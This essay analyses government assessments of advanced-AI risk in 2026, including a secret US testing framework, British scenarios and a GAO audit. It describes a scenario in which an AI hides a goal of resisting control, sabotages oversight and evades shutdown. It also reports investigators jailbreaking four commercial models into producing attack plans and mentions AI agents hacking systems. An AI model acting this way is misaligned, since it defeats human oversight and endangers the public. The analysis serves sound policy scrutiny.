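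### The confidential framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline for the framework that the executive order called for, and the next day its staff went through the text with selected companies. The tests and thresholds are classified. The Next Web reported that the framework itself is not, but the White House said it would not publish it. Because the framework is a set of rules rather than a study, withholding it is not suppression in the sense used for studies, but it raises much the same questions about who needs the text and what harm publication would do.

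Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials from several agencies review each model for up to 30 days, in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it.

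Even this summary leaves unclear whose access would be restricted. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean that a company's own staff would have restricted use of their model while the government examined it. That would be a significant safeguard, because companies often use powerful models internally before release. If "employees" meant only government employees, the restriction would be routine security. Reading the text itself would probably settle the question quickly.

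Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, though they may, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". But companies have more reason to mention reviews that went well than ones that went badly, and outsiders can't count the reviews that nobody mentions. Occasional announcements may therefore give the public too favourable a picture.

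Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries that the rules will be too burdensome, called the arrangement "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing". Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval.

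The order's ban on compulsory licensing only partly answers Thierer. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observed that developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, but know they might face legal and financial retaliation. Developers had seen what the government could do in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models. A company deciding whether to volunteer under such conditions and its competitors both need to know the rules.

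Kirsten Gillibrand led the Democratic senators who wrote in August, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The senators acknowledged that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns, but objected that even justified interventions do harm if the standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (quoted by CyberScoop).

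There is a reasonable case for keeping the exact threshold secret. Publishing it would show foreign laboratories which abilities worry the NSA, and a developer might train a model to score just below it. Secrecy gives only limited protection against the second risk, because the order lets developers ask whether a model qualifies, and they can learn roughly where the threshold is by asking about several. Neither argument applies to the general definitions, the length of the review, who conducts it or how the government chooses the "trusted partners" that get early access. Officials could also have withheld the text while they were still revising it, and at the August meeting it was unclear whether it was final. Since then the administration has given no public reason for not publishing the rulebook, which is unclassified.

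The framework also excludes open-weight models, which CAISI's public reviews used to cover, although Chinese open-weight models are among those that most worry the US government. CAISI can still test them, but a hospital choosing software or a bank preparing its defences may never see the results.

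## Published and pending government assessments of advanced AI

While officials were stopping CAISI's public reviews, other public bodies kept publishing assessments of catastrophic AI risk. In 2023 and again in 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote scenarios for AI in 2030. An international panel of experts wrote a safety report. In the United States, the intelligence agencies, a House committee and Congress's auditors each published an assessment. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, read MPs parts of a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

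| Assessment | Authors | Commissioner | Main judgement | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British scenarios, 2023 | Government Office for Science | British government, for its AI Safety Summit | Too little evidence to rule out an existential threat | Many experts thought the threat highly unlikely |
| British scenarios, June 2026 | The same office, with AISI and the technology department | British government, for its own planners | AI could cause existential harm if governments do not intervene | No likelihoods, by design |
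| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | More than 100 experts | Governments, after the 2023 summit | AI cannot yet escape human control | Too little evidence to say when or how it might |
| US threat assessment, March 2026 | National Intelligence Council, with the other agencies | Congress, by statute | Humans must keep control of AI | None given for AI |
| House intelligence committee report, August 2026 | Members of the committee | The committee itself | AI could help terrorists and hostile states plan deadlier attacks | Worded as a possibility |
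| Auditors' report, November 2026 | Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Senator Maggie Hassan | Four AI models on sale produced viable attack plans | Much of the detail was already online, and safeguards keep changing |
| Letter to Burnham, November 2026 | AISI | Not stated | AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it | "Highly uncertain" |

None of these assessments gives a numerical probability of catastrophe, and neither did RAND in 2024. The best-known figures come from people at AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, LBC reported in *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On the British probability yardstick, 10% counts as "highly unlikely", the phrase that the 2023 paper used, probably in its ordinary sense, for many experts' view. But a 10% chance over ten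 years is about 5% over five, which falls in the second-highest likelihood band of Britain's risk register. A minister could therefore find the same estimate reassuring or alarming, depending on which official scale they used.

### From "cannot rule out" to "could"

The British government wrote its first paper to inform discussions at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Its *Frontier AI* page says the paper does not represent government policy. Between April and September of that year, officials read the research and consulted more than 50 experts. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, they concluded that an existential threat would require AI systems to outpace the measures against them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

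The finding that nobody can rule out a threat is weak, because it may reflect how little anyone knows rather than how great the danger is. Expert forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. The paper also warned that many of those who predicted AGI would arrive soon had a commercial interest in saying so, while independent experts generally couldn't inspect the models.

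The scenarios were built more systematically than the Pentagon's climate study. Officials chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13. This is a good way to choose tests for a policy, but the experts weren't voting on likelihood, so it would be a mistake to give each scenario a one in five chance.

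The UK government's full report on these scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, is dated January 2024, but the government didn't publish it until April 2025. The reason for the delay is unclear, but slow clearance seems more likely than suppression because the 2023 paper had already presented the five scenarios.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, uses the same method and adds a sixth uncertainty, the effect on jobs.

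| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Whether people control it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of mental tasks | Mostly, and defences generally keep pace with attackers |
| Open Frontier | The same | Not always: attackers outpace defenders, and some rogue systems evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most mental tasks | Mostly, after dangerous incidents lead to better safety research |
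| Transformation Economy | The same | Mostly, though serious misuse continues |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | No: the leading system secretly resists control |

Take-Off resembles the loss of control that Gladstone AI described to the State Department. During training, the leading AI system acquires a goal of resisting human control, and its developers do not notice. It hides this goal, covertly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and makes the incidents that come to light look isolated. Because the United States is racing China, officials dismiss warnings and give the system control over critical services. The existential threat appears only in the outlook to 2040, as the most extreme case.

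Open Frontier may be more useful to planners than Take-Off. In Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028, but operators still lose control of some systems, which gather resources and run vast numbers of copies of themselves. A department that thinks Take-Off is far-fetched therefore can't conclude that loss of control is far-fetched too.

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against each one. The warning that AI could cause existential harm "without government intervention" therefore partly reflects that omission. British planners had also assumed no government action in an influenza pandemic, and then came to treat the deaths as a given. The 2026 paper at least stated the assumption openly and told readers to look for ways of changing the outcome.

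They also declined to estimate likelihoods, arguing that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. This is a fair reason to avoid false precision. But a department that can fund only one contingency plan still has to choose between Slow Burn and Take-Off, and without official estimates it will probably rely on somebody's private guess. Using five scenarios does avoid the fault that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in planning around a single worst case.

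### The international report and the American agencies

The International AI Safety Report also grew out of the Bletchley summit. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, before another summit in India. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the experts called AI's overall trajectory "deeply uncertain" and thought progress by 2030 could stop, slow, stay steady or accelerate dramatically, which rules out almost nothing. The report has more than 100 authors, which makes it hard for any one government to dictate the findings, but agreement among so many people tends to produce cautious wording.

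The panel acknowledged that standard tests can't reliably predict what a model will do in real use, and that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems. These gaps in the evidence affect how much weight to give the finding that AI can't yet escape control.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) annual threat assessment, published in March, states the agencies' official view, so the government can't disown it as a consultant's opinion. Its passage on AI is less than two pages long and mostly covers competition with China and military uses of AI. The assessment says in one sentence that it is essential for humans to "maintain control of the machines". This is more advice than assessment, because it doesn't explain how humans might lose control or how likely that is.

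The agencies were far more precise about missiles than about future AI. They projected that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They said little about future AI, which may be because they have decades of practice at counting weapons and very little at judging whether an AI system will follow instructions. They say the assessment deals mainly with the coming year, but that is a less likely explanation because their missile projection looks nine years ahead.

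Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, went further than the written assessment when she presented it to senators on 18 March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She had told the senators that she was giving the agencies' views, not her own. The written AI passage mentions the risk of AI autonomy in weaker terms, and she gave no evidence for the stronger claim.

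Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that US intelligence agencies gave AI much more prominence than in 2024 or 2025, but no longer meaningfully discussed its use for disinformation. The Trump administration had dismantled much of the government's work on disinformation, so a political explanation is plausible, though the analysts may have thought other uses of AI more important.

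### "Black swans" in the House report

On 31 August 2026 the House Intelligence Committee published a review, led jointly by Republicans and Democrats, of how well the United States had learned the lessons of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The committee's *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (2026) lists the evidence as classified and unclassified briefings, two public hearings and a round table with victims' families. One of the review's 20 recommendations is to address "Black Swan" risks from AI.

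The committee's main concern was that advanced language models could make it easier for terrorists and others to plan and carry out more destructive attacks. According to 凤凰网科技's *911事件25年后，美国又嗅到了新威胁* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC story, the committee's members wrote that AI companies try to stop their models from helping with things such as biological weapons, but that preventing this completely is very hard. They also urged the intelligence agencies, in the committee's report, to adopt advanced AI faster.

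The misuse of AI by terrorists is hardly a black swan in the usual sense of an event that almost nobody expected, since Congress's auditors were already testing for it. The phrase probably came from the hearings' theme of imagination. Benjamin Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who had advised the Biden White House on AI, told the committee that the 2001 attacks revealed a failure to take seriously a threat that fitted no existing category. He said AI presents a similar challenge, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). The comparison is a good argument for commissioning scenarios, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is.

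IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* reports that the committee also recommended reviewing classification standards because excessive secrecy can keep useful information from other agencies.

### Auditors who didn't ask permission

GAO's November report had the most direct evidence of the seven. Hassan, a Democrat, had asked how people could use commercial AI tools to threaten national security. In spring 2026, investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok using paid accounts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that they ran one test on each model, two about bombings and two about the electricity grid. Every model resisted at some point, but the investigators got past the safeguards each time and had a plan in less than 12 hours. Outside experts judged the plans viable.

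GAO published these findings but withheld the prompts, the details of the plans and the name of the model in each test, so readers can learn that the safeguards failed without learning how to defeat them. CAISI could have published and withheld roughly the same kinds of information from its own reviews.

Anthropic rightly objected that GAO had no baseline, so nobody could tell how much the models helped compared with what a person could do without them. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that GAO acknowledged the details were "not novel" but said the models had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months. That comparison is an estimate, and to measure the difference GAO would have needed a second group of investigators with the same task and only a search engine.

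One of the four companies, which GAO did not name, pointed out that a third of the more than 300 prompts received harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something safer. These results offer limited reassurance, because an attacker needs only a few successes. If each prompt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 300 would succeed.

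Four tests are too few to rank the companies, especially as the models faced different tasks, but they are enough to show a general weakness. If the safeguards had stopped a determined investigator half the time, all four would have failed only about 6% of the time. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, said it treats paid American accounts as lower-risk than free or foreign ones, so an attacker abroad might have found Grok harder to use.

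OpenAI said that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had produced three responses that broke its rules. But a real attacker whose prompt failed would try another, so rerunning the old prompts is a weak test of how well the new model resists attack.

### The letter that Burnham read

Burnham received AISI's letter over a weekend and read parts of it on the Monday to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. In the passages quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that the trend was accelerating. It said that whether AI could eventually build better AI without people was highly uncertain. It concluded that capabilities could outrun human control on the current course, but qualified this with the words "We believe, though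 remain highly uncertain".

AISI was therefore expressing low confidence in a possibility. The Associated Press (2026) paraphrased this as something AISI believed but was "not certain" of, which leaves out much of the doubt. Burnham put it more strongly, telling MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that self-improving AI had come a lot closer in recent months.

AISI's opinion deserves more weight than most because its staff test models before release. But the passages Burnham read contain no test results, so MPs had to take the reasoning on trust. Burnham also told them that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", a conclusion based on the attack's speed and nature. If he was right, the attack is evidence that people misuse AI, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will escape their control.

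Burnham shared this expert warning within days, whereas his government had still not released the longer text on ecosystem collapse. The AI letter supports his campaign for the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. Ministers are most open with studies that help them, so this disclosure is weak evidence that they would publish an inconvenient one.

### Two reports due in early 2027

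President Trump's White House has set up a task force to report on the risks of AI and what responsibility the federal government should have for it. The group is named the Super Intelligence Force because Trump calls AI "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, who succeeded Gabbard as director of national intelligence, leads it. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day clock. The deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027.

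At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The advisers are to assess three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and research that people could use for good or harm
- the control of AI models and accountability for them

The advisers have very little time. GAO's audit took about ten months and Gladstone AI's study thirteen, so the advisers will probably have to rely on evidence others have already collected.

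It is unclear whether the charter requires the task force to publish either report. The advisers' work is more likely to become public because a 1972 law generally gives the public access to federal advisory committees' reports, except for classified and other exempt material. The task force, however, consists of officials, and the same White House has kept its unclassified rules for testing AI models private.

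The officials behind the task force had made their views known before its work began. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quoted Clayton as saying that the president wanted the group to ensure the country stays ahead in superintelligence and puts the American people first. Trump had rejected calls for new regulation. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and said the companies should police themselves.

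These views needn't dictate the findings, and a White House that wanted only good news could have left the control of models off the list. But they could still narrow the answers the authors feel able to give. For example, "accountability" could mean legal liability, government inspections or a company's promise to check its own work, and officials could steer the advisers towards the last without changing any facts. If both reports come out, any large difference between them would show what officials did with the scientists' advice.

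Congress ordered the Pentagon to produce the second study in a law passed in December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) created a committee led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must examine the path towards AGI, adversaries' pursuit of it, the threat if they use it, and ways for humans to override AI systems. The deputy secretary must report to Congress's defence committees by 31 January 2027.

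The law is much clearer about publication than the White House has been. The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. But Congress set no date for publication and no limit on what can go into the annex. The Pentagon could therefore obey the law with a bland public report and a long classified annex, although members of Congress who had read both could object.

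The committee must plan for the "risk-informed adoption" of advanced AI. This wording assumes that the armed forces will adopt it, and nobody asked the committee to consider whether anyone should build AGI. All the committee's named members are defence officials. The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee can make AGI seem nearer or further away by choosing its own definition.

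GAO may also have more to publish. In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sent it a request about terrorists' use of AI.

### Britain's trouble getting access

Governments know much less about the newest AI models than the US government knew about nuclear reactors in 1964, when Brookhaven's scientists recalculated the consequences of a worst-case accident. This is because companies build the models and hold them, along with the training records and internal test results.

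The dispute over British testing in autumn 2026 showed how easily outside testers can lose access to AI models. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, but it did not say whether Anthropic had withheld its model.

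In October, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, a Press Association story, described this as the reversal of a White House ban on British access to the newest American models, after lobbying by Narayan. Anthropic may therefore have been following its own government's wishes in September. The story named OpenAI as another company under the ban, which is hard to reconcile with AISI having tested Astra. Perhaps the ban came later or had exceptions.

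Whoever was responsible, AISI could not insist on access, because it has no legal power to demand a model. Britain spends about eight times as much on AISI as the United States allocates to its own testing centre, but money doesn't solve this problem because the leading developers are mostly American. Depending on their goodwill also gives a testing body a reason to be tactful about what it finds.

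GAO avoided the problem by testing in secret, but that works only for models already on sale with their safeguards on, so it can't show what a model could do without safeguards or what a company has kept for itself. Gladstone AI relied on anonymous employees, whose claims readers couldn't check. The remaining option is to compel developers to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI told a House of Commons committee that governments should set the rules for AI, and Burnham wants developers to disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. The companies' support for regulation will mean more once they have a specific law to support or oppose.

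### Findings that expire

A British paper in 2023 reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, often got stuck in a loop. Its 2026 successor cited measurements by METR, a group that tests how long a task AI can finish alone. The length of software engineering tasks that AI could finish about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that rate, it would have grown about thirtyfold in the 15 months between the date on the first full scenario report and its publication. METR's tests cover tidy tasks with clear answers, so other abilities may have improved more slowly. Even so, no test of an AI model will still be useful after seven years, as Germany's study of an invented coronavirus was.

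A finding that AI can't yet do something may be out of date by the time anyone reads it, whereas if a test shows that a model can find flaws in software, later models will almost certainly be able to do it too. The International AI Safety Report's judgement on loss of control came five months before OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face. Narayan cited another incident, in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Both incidents were far smaller than the disasters the panel had in mind, and they don't prove that it was wrong about AI as it stood in February, but they are a good reason not to rely on its judgement in December.

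Safeguards can become stronger or weaker after they are tested, because companies repair weaknesses and attackers discover new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson objected to GAO's report on the grounds that the tests took place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the report as a guide to November's models. But if age alone were enough to dismiss a finding, no careful audit of AI would count, since a company will always have released something newer by the time the auditors finish.

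Authors can partly keep an assessment from becoming obsolete by choosing its subject carefully. The British scenarios describe conditions in 2030 rather than particular models, so they remain relevant when a new model is released. For tests, quick publication matters more than a polished report, provided the authors state which version they tested and when.

### Assessing a technology you want to sell

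The governments that assess AI also want to profit from it. The American threat assessment calls leadership in AI an advantage for the country. The British scenarios predict that AI will become the main source of productivity growth, and the department that helped write them also promotes the British AI industry. The 2026 edition added Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and AI stays mostly under control, to give what it called a more balanced picture. This was probably reasonable, since a set of only grim scenarios would have been a poor planning tool. But a department that hopes for Augmented Growth may find it easier to plan for that scenario than for Take-Off.

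The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. With AI, though, the pressure is not always to reassure. An American agency that wants money to compete with China has reason to stress how powerful AI will be, and Burnham has reason to stress its dangers while he seeks a treaty-like agreement.

As with the Pentagon's climate scenario, a finding that goes against its sponsor's interests deserves some extra trust. The British warning about existential harm deserves some of that trust because it came from a government that was counting on AI for growth. Gabbard's call for human control deserves less, because the administration could agree with it without giving anything up. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The science advisers' work on model control could be a harder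 test for the White House. If they conclude that companies can't reliably control their own models, the White House will find it difficult to accept the report and still let those companies police themselves.
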